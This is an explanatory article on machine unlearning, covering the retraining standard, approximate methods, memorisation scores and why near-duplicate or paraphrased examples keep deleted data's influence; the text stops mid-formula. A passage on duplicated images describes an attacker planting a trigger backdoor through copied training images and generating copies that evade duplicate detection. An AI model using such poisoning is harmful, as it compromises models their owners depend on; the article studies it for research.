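# What makes data hard to unlearn: feature overlap and entanglement between training examples in neural networks

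## What does it mean to unlearn a training example?

Machine unlearning is research on how to remove the influence of chosen training examples from a model after training. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang coined the term in 2015. The early motive was mostly legal. European data-protection law gives people a "right to be forgotten", but deleting someone's photographs from a database does not change a model already trained on them. Researchers have since applied the idea to mislabelled or poisoned data, copyrighted books, and knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

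The obvious way to remove training examples from a model is to retrain it from scratch without them. This works, but retraining a large model for every request is far too expensive, so most researchers look for cheaper approximations. These approximations work less well when the examples to remove resemble examples that stay.

### The parts of the problem

A neural network that sorts animal photographs by species might learn from a training set of 50,000 labelled pictures, 5,000 of which show cats. The network has millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In training, it labels a small batch of pictures, and a formula called the loss scores how wrong those labels are. The training algorithm then computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. It moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss,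 then takes the next batch and repeats the process for many thousands of steps.

Every photograph therefore acts on the same shared weights. Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* that logging every training step and then undoing the ones that used a given photograph takes a lot of storage, and can still give a poor copy of the network that would have resulted without those steps. The copy can be poor because every later step started from weights that the earlier steps had already changed.

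During training, the network learns features, which are properties of the input that it represents and uses, such as pointed ears or striped fur. Researchers usually think of a feature as a direction in the network's activations, the numbers that its units output for a given image. An image's embedding is the full list of activations at a chosen layer. Researchers who study image classifiers mostly take the embedding from the layer just before the one that picks the label. Two photographs of tabbies typically have embeddings that are close together.

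Now suppose the owner of five of the cat photographs asks for their removal. Those five are the forget set, and the other 49,995 pictures are the retain set. The network learned about pointed ears from those five, but also from the other 4,995 cat photographs and no doubt from some pictures of foxes.

### The retraining standard

The usual standard of success is the retrained model, a network trained from scratch on the retain set alone. The forget set cannot have influenced it, because the forget set was never there. Training involves chance, however (the starting weights and the order of the pictures are random), so two retraining runs end with slightly different weights. The formal definition therefore compares probabilities. Write $U$ for the network that the unlearning procedure produces and $R$ for the retrained one. The procedure achieves $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-unlearning if, for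 every set $B$ of possible networks,

$$\Pr[U \in B] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[R \in B] + \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr[R \in B] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U \in B] + \delta.$$

For any set of networks, unlearning and retraining produce a network in that set with nearly equal probability. The parameter $\varepsilon$ limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and $\delta$ allows a small deviation from that limit.

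When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, the unlearning is exact. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2024) states that the only known exact methods for neural networks involve retraining. Some schemes reduce the computation by training several models on separate slices of the data, so that a deletion affects only some of them, but in the worst case they need about as much computation as plain retraining. All other methods are approximate, and nobody knows the values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ for most of them, so researchers test them by experiment.

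A network retrained without the five cats will usually still label them as cats, because it has thousands of other cats to learn from. In *SalUn*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023) removed a random tenth of the training images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, and retrained the network. The retrained network labelled 94.76% of the removed images correctly, about the same as the 94.26% it achieved on test images that no version of the network had trained on. A network that failed on all the removed images would therefore be further from the standard set by retraining.

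*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field uses "unlearning" for two different goals. The paper uses "untraining" for undoing the effect of the specific examples in the forget set, which is what the definition above describes. It proposes reserving "unlearning" for removing the whole concept that the examples represent, so that the right comparison is a network trained without any cats at all. Deleting one owner's photographs calls for untraining, while removing knowledge of how to make a pathogen calls for unlearning, since a model that can reconstruct the recipe from other documents is no safer.

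The retraining standard also faces technical objections, two of which Kurmanji and colleagues report from earlier work. First, training on two datasets with no examples in common can produce almost identical weights, so matching a retrained model's weights does not prove that anything has been unlearned. Second, retraining with different settings produces different networks, so a sound unlearning method may score poorly because it does not match one particular retrained model. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) still calls retraining the "de facto gold standard".

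### How approximate methods work

The mildest method is fine-tuning on the retain set, which means continuing to train on the 49,995 remaining pictures and relying on the network's tendency to forget examples it is no longer trained on. This carries little risk, but it may also remove very little.

Gradient ascent, also called NegGrad, reverses training on the forget set by moving the weights at each step in the direction that raises the loss on the five cats. It does nothing to protect the model's performance on the other cats, which depends on the same weights. Zhao and colleagues note that it tends to cause a large drop in the model's general performance.

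Kurmanji and colleagues proposed NegGrad+ as a stronger baseline that combines fine-tuning and gradient ascent. It lowers the loss on the retain set while raising it on the forget set, and a weight between 0 and 1 sets the balance. A weight of 1 gives plain fine-tuning, and a weight of 0 gives plain gradient ascent (*Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases*, 2023).

Relabelling methods train the network on false labels. In the simplest version, random labelling, the five cats get labels such as "horse" or "frog". SalUn, the method of Fan and colleagues, limits the damage by computing the gradient of the loss on the forget set and updating only the weights where that gradient is large. They set the cut-off at the median, which leaves half the weights unchanged, and add ordinary training on the retain set.

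A common method for language models is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which was developed in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li and colleagues, 2024) to remove hazardous knowledge. It works on the model's activations instead of its answers. *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) describes RMU as pushing the activations for all forget-set text at one chosen layer towards a single fixed random vector, while keeping the activations for retain-set text close to their original values. If the push succeeds completely, the later layers receive the same input for every forgotten passage and cannot tell the passages apart.

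### How researchers measure the result

Forget accuracy is the share of forget-set examples that the network labels correctly after unlearning, and retain accuracy is the same share for the retain set. Researchers usually also measure accuracy on held-out test images. The target for each measure is the retrained model's accuracy on the same data, so low forget accuracy is not a success in itself. An exception comes from Kurmanji and colleagues, who want the highest possible error on the forget set when it carries a bias that the model should never reproduce.

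Accuracy is a coarse measure, since a network may give the same label as before with less confidence. Membership inference is a finer test, in which an attacker uses the network's confidence or loss on an example to try to work out whether it was in the training set. In the basic version used by Kurmanji and colleagues, the attacker is a small classifier that learns to separate forgotten examples from test examples by their losses, and 50% accuracy, equal to chance, counts as a perfect defence. When the forget set was one whole class of CIFAR-10, their attacker scored 71.1% against the original network and 49.3% against the retrained one. An unlearning method can fail this test by forgetting too much as well as too little. If the network does unusually badly on five particular cat images, the attacker can guess that someone asked for them to be deleted.

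Other papers report membership inference differently. Fan and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues train the attacker to separate the retain set from test data, then report the share of forget-set examples that it classifies as outside the training set. Again the aim is to match retraining. The results of Fan and colleagues for the random tenth of CIFAR-10 give an idea of how the numbers behave:

| Method | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Test accuracy | Forget set classified as "not in training" | Minutes |
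|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 94.76% | 100.00% | 94.26% | 12.88% | 43.29 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.37% | 99.88% | 94.06% | 2.70% | 2.37 |
| Gradient ascent | 99.31% | 99.50% | 94.01% | 1.70% | 0.13 |
| Random labels | 92.39% | 99.67% | 92.83% | 37.36% | 2.64 |
| SalUn | 97.15% | 99.62% | 93.93% | 14.39% | 2.66 |

Fine-tuning and gradient ascent had little effect on the forget set here. Random labelling overshot, because although its forget accuracy is not far below the target, the attacker judges almost three times as many forgotten images to be outside the training set as it does after retraining. Even for the retrained network, which never trained on these images, the attacker correctly classifies only 12.88% of them. It places the rest in the training set, presumably because the network is about as confident on an easy new image as on an old one. This attack is weak, so a good score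 on it is weak evidence of unlearning. Kurmanji and colleagues also adapt a much stronger attack, in which the attacker knows the unlearning algorithm and runs it on many networks of their own for comparison.

### The memorisation score

Some training examples matter far more to the network's behaviour than others. The memorisation score, which Vitaly Feldman introduced, puts a number on this. For example $i$, with picture $x_i$ and label $y_i$, in a training set $D$,

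$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[f(x_i) = y_i \mid f \text{ trained on } D] - \Pr[f(x_i) = y_i \mid f \text{ trained on } D \text{ without } i].$$

Two invented examples show how widely the score can vary. Of 100 networks trained with an ordinary photo of a tabby, 98 label it "cat"; of 100 trained without it, 97 do. Its score is 0.98 − 0.97 = 0.01. The second example is a photo of a cat mislabelled "horse". Of 100 networks trained with it, 95 label it "horse" because they have learned the wrong label. Of 100 trained without it, only one does. Its score is 0.95 − 0.01 = 0.94.

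Computing the score directly for a set of 50,000 images would take millions of training runs. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) estimated it with far less computation. They trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes, giving each network a random 70% of the images. For each image, they compared the networks that had trained on it with those that had not. Images with scores near 0 were typical of their class, while those with scores near 1 were atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled. High scores were common, with 18,099 of the 50,000 training images scoring above 0.25. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset, about 32% scored 0.3 or more.

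A low score means that the other training pictures supply enough of the same features for the network to classify the tabby correctly without training on it. The network may still have learned from the tabby when it was in the training set.

### Three meanings of "hard to unlearn"

Papers that call an example hard to unlearn may have quite different complaints in mind.

One complaint is that information remains after the deletion. In the most demanding version, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Forgetting Similar Samples* that unlearning should remove all of an example's influence, including whatever it shares with similar examples in the retain set. They find that even retraining from scratch falls short of this. The definition given earlier uses retraining as the standard, so they are in effect rejecting that definition. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*,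 make a narrower complaint that keeps retraining as the standard. They look for slightly altered copies of forgotten images that the unlearned network still recognises but the retrained one does not. With very small alterations, they found such copies for more than 7% of the forgotten CIFAR-10 images.

Another complaint is that the removal harms the model's performance on retained data. If the model is pushed to classify five tabbies as "horse", it may also misclassify other tabbies with similar embeddings. Zhao and colleagues expect this wherever the forget and retain sets are entangled, meaning that their embeddings intermingle. They propose an entanglement score to measure how much the two sets do so.

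The amount of unlearning needed depends on how much the original network differs from one retrained without the forget set. If the forget set consists of highly memorised examples, the two networks produce very different outputs on it, and the unlearning method has, as Zhao and colleagues put it, "more work" to do. If the examples have memorisation scores near 0, the outputs are already similar, and leaving the original network unchanged may be good enough.

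These complaints apply to different examples. The ordinary tabby is about as hard as an example can be if the aim is to rid the network of everything it has in common with that picture, but trivial if the aim is to match retraining. For the cat labelled "horse", matching retraining is the harder aim because the network's answer has to change, and removal is the easier one because few other pictures support the old answer. Damage to retained data depends on the method as well as the example, and a method that leaves the network unchanged causes none. Zhao and colleagues combine damage and distance from retraining into a single "tug-of-war" metric, which compares the unlearned and retrained models' accuracy on forget, retain and test data. So when one paper reports that memorised examples are the hard ones and another reports that typical examples are, the two findings may be consistent.

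## Why does a deleted example leave traces when similar examples remain?

Suppose a cat owner took twenty photographs of their cat in the same minute and wants five removed, while the other fifteen stay in the retain set. A network retrained without the five will still learn what the cat looks like from the rest. Researchers disagree about whether this means unlearning has failed. Xu and colleagues think it does, and they built datasets to show how much of a deleted example can survive.

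### Deleting an image that has near-copies

Ordinary datasets contain many similar examples, but usually no record of which ones resemble each other. Xu and colleagues therefore made their own datasets from MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. From each source, they chose three target images and made five altered copies, or companions, of every target. They made each companion by dividing the target into blocks of two by two pixels and blacking out a random 30% of the blocks for MNIST, 10% for Fashion-MNIST and 5% for CIFAR-10. They then added 482 other images to bring each training set to 500.

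The researchers looked for traces with data reconstruction, which uses a network's weights to produce images resembling its training data. They trained a network, reconstructed images from it and kept the one closest to the target, the image to be deleted. Then they retrained the network from scratch without the target, and reconstructed and selected an image in the same way. They scored each selected image's similarity to the target with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 when two images are identical.

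On MNIST, retraining without the target lowered the similarity between the target and its reconstruction by 0.24 to 0.33 when the training set had no companions, but by at most about 0.02 when it did. For an image that stayed in the training set, the similarity changed by about 0.01 in both settings. With companions present, deleting a target therefore affected its reconstruction hardly more than keeping it did.

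They report the same pattern on the other two datasets. It also held on MNIST when they made the companions by adding random noise, and when they relabelled the target instead of retraining. Three targets per dataset is a very small sample, but the gap on MNIST is wide enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

However, the experiment's design makes this result very likely. Xu and colleagues stress that the companions differ considerably from the targets pixel by pixel. That is true of each companion individually, but together the five contain almost all of the target. An MNIST image has 196 blocks, and the chance that all five companions hide a given block is $0.3^5$, or about 0.0024. On average, only about half a block of the target is missing from every companion, so deleting the target removes hardly any of its content from the dataset.

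Xu and colleagues also checked whether deleting a target made its companions harder to reconstruct. It mostly did not, as expected, because the companions were still in the training set. However, the score for one CIFAR-10 companion changed by 0.17.

### Why one neighbour can be enough

A short formula in Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning*, explains why a retrained model can do well on an example it never trained on. It applies to models that predict a number, such as the energy of a crystal. Write $f$ for the retrained model, $x_f$ and $y_f$ for the deleted input and its true value, and $x_r$ and $y_r$ for a similar example that stays. Then

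$$|f(x_f) - y_f| \le |f(x_r) - y_r| + |f(x_f) - f(x_r)| + |y_r - y_f|.$$

The left side is the model's error on the deleted example. The right side contains its error on the neighbour, the change in its prediction between the two inputs, and the difference between their true values. Training on the neighbour usually makes its error small. If the model also makes similar predictions for similar inputs, and the true values are close, the error on the deleted example must be small too.

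Polat and colleagues define an example's deletion floor as the expected loss on that example after the model is retrained without it. In a simulation, they generated families of nearly identical data points, deleted one member of a family and retrained. When the deleted point had no relatives, the median loss on it was 0.326 times the original model's test error. With one relative left, the figure was 0.041, about an eighth as much. With fifteen left, it was 0.020, so most of the drop came from the first relative. All the families grew together, so the settings with more relatives also had more training data overall, which may account for part of the drop.

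A deleted example can have a low floor even if it affected the model. Polat and colleagues compared two models on the same 200 deletions from a database of crystals. The model with more features and a weaker penalty on large weights had the lower loss after retraining in 132 cases. Yet its prediction for the deleted crystal also changed more than the other model's in 172 cases. How well a model predicts an example after deletion is therefore a poor guide to how much the model had depended on it.

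### Paraphrases in language models

For language models, Xu and colleagues used question-and-answer pairs from PKU-Alignment, a safety dataset that includes harmful requests. They chose it partly because open models were unlikely to know its contents. They picked 50 target pairs, had another language model paraphrase each one many times, and kept 50 paraphrases per target. Two of these pairs, for instance, ask in quite different words how to sabotage a neighbour's car, and their answers recommend the same tool. The targets, their paraphrases and 2,450 other pairs made up a dataset of 5,000.

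They fine-tuned several models of one to three billion weights on these pairs, applied an unlearning method to the targets, and asked the questions again. They scored the answers with ROUGE, which measures how much of the wording overlaps with a reference answer. The eight methods came from four families:

- gradient ascent, in two versions;
- negative preference optimisation, also in two versions, which lowers the probability of the unwanted answers while keeping the model near its original behaviour;
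- training on random answers, in three versions;
- task vectors, which edits the weights by simple arithmetic.

Some versions preserve the model's behaviour on the retain set by continuing to train on it, and others by penalising changes in the model's outputs on it.

After unlearning, the models could still answer the paraphrased questions. On the smallest Llama model, seven of the eight methods left scores below their level before unlearning but above their level before fine-tuning. The exception was gradient ascent combined with training on the retain set, which damaged the model so badly that it could no longer answer properly. Paraphrases in the training data also made the targets harder to remove. Almost all targets had higher scores after unlearning than when the model had trained without paraphrases. Some methods did not follow this pattern on one model, OPT-1.3B, which Xu and colleagues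 attribute to the methods working poorly on that model.

These results are harder to interpret than the image results because there is no retrained model to compare them with. Xu and colleagues omitted this comparison because retraining a language model from scratch is costly. But the targets entered the models during fine-tuning, so repeating only the fine-tuning without them would have been enough. The resulting model would presumably also answer the target questions well, having trained on 50 paraphrases of each. Without it, we can't tell how much of a high score comes from the paraphrases and how much from the method's failure to unlearn the targets.

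Another experiment gives clearer evidence that the methods failed. The models were trained on the targets but not on their paraphrases, yet after unlearning they still answered the paraphrased questions better than before fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues attribute this to similar examples left in the training data, but that data contained no paraphrases. More likely, the methods suppressed one wording of the answer and left it available through others. Some of the improvement might also come from general practice at answering in the dataset's style, which a comparison with a retrained model would have shown.

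*Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) reports an apparently opposite effect of paraphrases. Across four combinations of dataset and model and six unlearning set-ups, unlearning was consistently more effective in models fine-tuned on several descriptions of each fact than in models fine-tuned on one, so the paper recommends adding paraphrases. However, its goal is to remove a fact while preserving unrelated ones, whereas Xu and colleagues unlearn one wording and leave 50 others in the retain set. Paraphrases may make it easier to remove the content they share but harder to remove only one of them.

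### What the mutual-information argument assumes

Xu and colleagues back their experiments with a short proof. They define the influence of an example $x_i$ on a model $M$ as the mutual information $I(x_i; M)$, which is how much the model reveals about the example, measured in bits. For a target $x_i$ and a companion $x_j$, they split the companion's influence in two:

$$I(x_j; M) = I(x_j; M \mid x_i) + I(x_j; x_i; M).$$

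The first term on the right is the information the model provides about the companion once the target is known. The second is the information shared by the model, the companion, and the target. This shared term is assumed to be positive because the examples are similar. The influences of the target and companion therefore overlap, so removing the target leaves part of its influence behind in the companion.

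The shared term can be negative even when two examples are similar. Suppose each example is a single bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, the two agree 90% of the time, and the model records only whether they differ. The model alone provides no information about the companion's value, so $I(x_j; M) = 0$. Someone who already knows the target can use the model to work out the companion exactly, gaining about 0.47 bits, so the shared term is about −0.47 bits. Networks do not train this way, and they probably do learn much the same thing from two similar photographs, but that is an assumption about training that the proof does not establish.

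A larger difficulty is the definition of influence. A thermometer in one garden carries information about the temperature next door, although the air next door has no effect on it. Similarly, a retrained network can carry plenty of information about a target it never trained on, because it trained on the companions. Xu and colleagues say that $I(x_i; M)$ should ideally be zero after unlearning. Retraining cannot achieve that while a companion remains, so their definition guarantees the conclusion that retraining fails. The memorisation score instead measures what changes when the example is removed from the training set.

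Removing every trace of a deleted picture of a handwritten 3 would also require the network to forget the digit, because any network that can recognise a 3 reveals something about the picture. Xu and colleagues do not want that, so they limit the demand to examples that a clustering algorithm groups closely with the deleted one. They acknowledge that nobody has an exact definition of similarity.

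### Has unlearning failed?

Xu and colleagues base their argument on the original definition of unlearning, which says that a model should behave as if the deleted examples had never influenced it. Under this definition, a network has not unlearned an example if someone can still reconstruct that example from it.

Under the retraining standard, these traces are consistent with successful unlearning, because a network retrained without the target would show them too. It would learn the same information from the similar examples that remain, which nobody asked to delete. Similarly, a network retrained without five of its cat images still labels those images as cats.

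The retraining standard ignores how examples got into the retain set. Xu and colleagues made the companions in these experiments from the targets, so each target did affect the network through its copies. Ignoring the examples' origin is reasonable when two people happen to photograph similar cats, but less obviously so when one person has copied the other's picture.

Even so, the retraining standard is the more workable way to define what a single example contributed. Xu and colleagues' findings are stronger evidence that a forget set was too small than that retraining does not work. Triantafillou and colleagues note that if the forget set contains every training example of a concept, removing the examples and removing the concept are the same task. For images, Xu and colleagues propose also deleting the most similar retained examples, which brings the forget set closer to that case.

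Insisting that the model should fail on the deleted example conflicts with matching a retrained model, and Polat and colleagues calculate by how much. Take a loss that runs from 0 to $B$. Suppose that retraining leaves an average loss of $\Phi$ on the deleted example, and that someone demands a higher loss $\tau$. With $\delta = 0$ in the formal definition of unlearning, the procedure must have

$$\varepsilon \ge \max\left\{\log\frac{\tau}{\Phi},\ \log\frac{B-\Phi}{B-\tau}\right\}.$$

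If $B$ is 1, raising the average loss from 0.1 to 0.5 requires an $\varepsilon$ of at least $\log 5$, or about 1.6. An $\varepsilon$ that large allows some outcomes to be five times as likely after unlearning as after retraining. The better the neighbours support a deleted example, the lower $\Phi$ is, and the further the model has to move from the retrained one to fail on that example.

In the crystal data, for example, gradient ascent pushed the median loss on deleted crystals to 3.08 times its value after retraining and raised the model's test error by 8.3%. The original model, left unchanged, was much closer to the target, with a median loss 0.93 times the retrained value.

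### Duplicated images and text

Exact duplicates are the simplest case. In *Data Duplication*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who copies some of a company's training images, adds the copies to the training set, and later demands their deletion. To trace the effect, they put a trigger on both the originals and the copies, a pattern that makes the network assign any image bearing it to a chosen class. On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked 99.98% of the time before unlearning. It still worked 99.96% of the time after retraining without the copies, with the originals still in the training set.

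Ye and colleagues also call this a failure of retraining, but the network had learned the trigger from the images that stayed. The choice of definition matters in practice because the attacker in their scenario can point to the working trigger and accuse the company of ignoring the request, even though the company did what the attacker asked. If the company tries to stop the trigger from working, it may ruin the model. Relabelling the attacker's copies cut the trigger's success on them to 1.14%, but test accuracy fell from 68.62% to 11.77%, barely better than guessing among ten classes.

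Removing duplicates before training would help only if the company can find them. Ye and colleagues trained a network to generate copies that look different from the originals but produce similar features. They report that these copies can get past duplicate-detection software.

Text has the same problem even without an attacker. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) trained language models from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text. It gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded where the model produced the next 25 exactly. It then deleted those 50-token passages from the training data and retrained from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages word for word.

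Liu and colleagues searched the original data for close matches to a random handful of these passages and found near-duplicates of each one. Many of the surviving passages are standard web text, such as family-history pages that repeat the same sentences with a different surname. Deleting one page leaves the shared sentences on the others.

A stricter rule deleted any text that shared a run of five tokens with a target passage. The share of passages that the retrained model could complete then fell to about 1%, and more of these were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals, which a model can continue without having seen a copy. But the stricter rule removed about 31% of all the training text, much of it unrelated to the target passages, whereas deleting only exact matches had removed about 0.05%.

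Another experiment by Liu and colleagues closely parallels the blacked-out images. They took recent texts that the models were very unlikely to have been trained on and made up to 2,000 damaged copies of each, replacing many of the tokens with random ones. Even when they replaced about half the tokens, a small model fine-tuned on the copies could reproduce the original word for word, although the full text was spread across the copies and no single one contained it.

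### What the person asking for deletion gets

Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*, distinguish two things someone might want from deletion. Under "deletion-as-confidentiality", other people cannot tell whether Alice deleted her data or never supplied any. This suits private file storage, but a public bulletin board could never satisfy it, because other users have already read her posts. They propose "deletion-as-control" as an alternative. After Alice's request, the company's behaviour must not depend on her data, except where the data has already affected other people. If Bob reposted Alice's posts, his copies can stay when she deletes hers.

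Retraining gives Alice roughly this kind of control. The company stops using what she supplied, but the model may still reproduce it from Bob's copy. The standard that Xu and colleagues defend is closer to confidentiality, and would protect Alice better if she wants the content itself to disappear. To meet that standard, the company would have to delete Bob's data without his asking, and decide how closely a post must resemble Alice's to be deleted too.

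Differential privacy is a way of training that limits in advance how much any one record can affect the model. Cohen and colleagues show that a company that trains this way and then deletes the dataset can satisfy deletion-as-control without changing the model, which Alice might not expect. Near-copies weaken this protection because the limit applies to each record separately. Triantafillou and colleagues note that in the standard guarantee for a group of $k$ records, the limit is $k$ times as loose.

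If Alice is mainly concerned about what the model might output, she needs something other than the removal of her record. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) distinguish removing data from suppressing outputs, for example with a filter. They point out that a model trained without any copyrighted image of Spiderman might still produce pictures that resemble him. Filters are also imperfect, and lawyers have not settled how far the European right to erasure applies to trained models.

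The owner of the cat photographs is in a better position than Alice because they also own the fifteen similar pictures and can ask for all twenty to be removed. Retraining without the twenty would probably satisfy Xu and colleagues as well, provided nobody else had photographed the cat.

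## How does removing one example change the model's behaviour on others?

When a photograph is deleted from the training set, similar photographs that remain can preserve much of what the network learned from it. Editing the network to change its answer on the deleted photograph also tends to change its answers on the similar ones.

### One gradient step

Suppose a network with weights $w$ outputs a single score $f(x; w)$ for an input $x$, such as its score for "cat". Write $x_f$ for an example in the forget set and $x_r$ for one in the retain set. To lower the score on $x_f$ as fast as possible, move the weights against the gradient of that score:

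$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta\,\nabla f(x_f; w),$$

where $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the step. The same change in the weights also affects the score on $x_r$. To find out how much, multiply the change in each weight by that weight's effect on the retained score, and add up the results:

$$f(x_r; w_{\text{new}}) - f(x_r; w) \approx -\eta\,\nabla f(x_r; w)\cdot\nabla f(x_f; w).$$

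The dot is the inner product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and sums the products. If both scores depend on the same weights in the same way, the inner product is large and the scores fall together. If it is zero, a small step barely changes the retained score, and if it is negative, the retained score rises. Gradient ascent and relabelling follow the gradient of a loss rather than the score, but this only multiplies the step by a number that depends on the forgotten example. The change in the retained score is still proportional to the inner product.

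In a linear model, the score is a weighted sum of the features, $f(x; w) = w \cdot x$. Its gradient with respect to the weights is the feature vector $x$, so the retained score changes by exactly $-\eta\, x_r \cdot x_f$, however large the step. The same is true of a deep network if only its last layer changes, with embeddings as the feature vectors. In the linear examples below, "overlap" means the inner product of two feature vectors of length 1, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

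### A model with two examples

Take a linear model with two features. The forgotten example has features (1, 0), the retained one has (0.8, 0.6), and both have the label 1. Both vectors have length 1, and their overlap is 0.8.

Suppose we want to lower the score on the forgotten example from 1 to 0. The smallest weight change that does this is (−1, 0), which also lowers the score on the retained example by 0.8, nearly as much.

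To protect the retained example, the edit must be at right angles to (0.8, 0.6). The edit (−1, 1.33) meets both conditions, but its length is 1.67 instead of 1. For a general overlap $\rho$, the length is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}},$$

which comes to about 7 when the overlap is 0.99. The length matters because it limits how far the score on any other input of length 1 can move. A long edit can leave the retained example untouched and still badly disturb inputs that nobody checked.

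With more retained examples, a harmless edit may not exist. Suppose an example with features (0.8, −0.6) also stays. Adding its features to those of the other retained example gives (1.6, 0), which is 1.6 times the forgotten example. The score on the forgotten example is therefore the sum of the two retained scores divided by 1.6, and no edit can change it without changing at least one of them. In general, no harmless edit exists when some weighted sum of the retained feature vectors equals the forgotten one.

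### What retraining would do

This doesn't settle whether the score on the forgotten example should fall to 0. Under the retraining standard, the unlearned model should give the same outputs as a model trained on the retained example alone. But many choices of weights fit a single example perfectly, including the original weights, which still reflect the forgotten example. Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025), in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization*, therefore define the target as the simplest model that fits the retain set. For linear models, they take this to be the one with the shortest weight vector (the smallest norm). Ordinary gradient descent on a linear regression also reaches this solution if the weights start at zero.

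The shortest weights that fit both examples are (1, 0.33), and the shortest that fit only the retained one are (0.8, 0.6). The retrained model outputs 0.8 on the forgotten example, although it never trained on it. Matching retraining means lowering that score by only 0.2, with an edit of length 0.33. Here is the same calculation for other overlaps, with both edits keeping the retained score at 1:

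| Overlap | Score on the forgotten example after retraining | Length of the edit that matches retraining | Length of the edit that forces the score to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 7.09 |

When the overlap is zero, the same edit matches retraining and forces the score to 0. As the overlap grows, the edit needed to match retraining gets shorter, while the edit needed to force the score to 0 gets longer. At an overlap of 0.99, the second edit is 100 times as long as the first.

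This holds only if the two examples have the same label. If the forgotten example had the label −1, like a cat mislabelled as a horse, the original weights would be (−1, 3) and retraining would raise its score from −1 to 0.8. The edit to the weights would have length 3, or about 14 if the overlap were 0.99. Overlap with correctly labelled neighbours therefore makes it harder to match the retrained model's output on a mislabelled example.

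### Why fine-tuning on the retain set forgets so little

Fine-tuning doesn't train on the forget set, so it avoids the forced edits. *Understanding Fine-tuning in Approximate Unlearning* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) explains why fine-tuning also tends not to remove what the model learned from those examples. The paper studies linear regression with more features than examples and no label noise, so the original model fits every example perfectly. It describes fine-tuning as finding the weights closest to the original ones that fit the retained examples used for fine-tuning. The original weights already fit those examples, so fine-tuning doesn't change the weights. In the two-example model, the score on the forgotten example stays at 1 instead of falling to 0.8.

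Block and colleagues prove that if a model fits all its training data exactly, any unlearning method that combines the loss gradients on that data changes the model only through whatever random noise it adds. The gradient is zero on every example, so gradient ascent on the forget set does nothing.

Ding and colleagues consider two cases. In the first, no feature is active in both the forget set and the retain set. A retrained model puts no weight on the forget set's features, so it predicts nothing useful about the forgotten examples, whereas the fine-tuned model still predicts them perfectly. In the second case, some features are active in both sets. The fine-tuned model again has zero loss on both sets, however many features they share, but the retrained model can now use the shared features to predict something about the forgotten examples. In this theory, overlap therefore changes how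 well a model should predict the forgotten examples after unlearning, but it is not the reason fine-tuning fails.

Ding and colleagues correct the fine-tuning method by first setting some weights to zero, which they call masking. When the forget and retain sets have distinct features, masking the weights on the forget set's features gives the same losses as retraining. When the sets share features, they prove that keeping the shared ones leaves the loss on the retain set at zero. Discarding them raises that loss unless the fine-tuning examples are varied enough to restore what was lost. They conclude that shared features should be kept, and a simulation with 40 features, eight of them shared, supports this conclusion.

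This advice works less well for near-copies, because masking can remove only what is unique to the forget set, and a near-copy has very little that is unique. In the two-example model, the forgotten example has no feature of its own, because the retained example also uses the first feature. Keeping the shared feature means masking nothing, so the forgotten score stays at 1. Discarding it and then fine-tuning brings the retained score back to 1 and the forgotten score to 0.64, slightly closer to the target of 0.8.

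The weights of a deep network do not correspond to features one by one, so applying the idea there takes another step. SalUn updates the weights where the forget-set loss has a large gradient. Ding and colleagues instead freeze the weights where the retain-set loss has a large gradient and update the rest, again combining random labels with ordinary training on the retain set. They tested this over five runs with a ResNet-18, a common image classifier.

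Plain fine-tuning failed much as the theory predicts. When random CIFAR-100 images were removed, the fine-tuned network misclassified 0.11% of them, while the retrained network misclassified 24.75%. Fine-tuning did cause a little forgetting when a whole CIFAR-10 class was removed, with 8.36% of the class misclassified, so it has slightly more effect in real networks than in the linear model.

The evidence for the new mask is weaker. When random CIFAR-10 images were removed, its results differed from those of retraining by an average of 0.88 percentage points across four measures, compared with 1.39 for SalUn and 4.48 for fine-tuning. However, the theory predicts an advantage in retain accuracy, where the new mask scored 99.72% and SalUn scored 99.62%. That difference of 0.1 points is smaller than the variation between runs, which was about 0.2 points for both methods.

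### What happens when the method pushes on the forget set

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, study the more forceful methods and measure damage by comparing them with retraining. Their first result concerns gradient ascent on a single example in linear regression. They assume noisy labels and more examples than features, so the original model still has some error on each example and the gradient is not zero.

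Each step multiplies the model's error on the forgotten example by the same factor, which is greater than 1. The error on a retained example changes at each step by an amount proportional to the overlap. In a large training set, the extra squared error on the retained example, compared with retraining, is approximately

$$(x_r \cdot x_f)^2 \times c \times \sigma^2,$$

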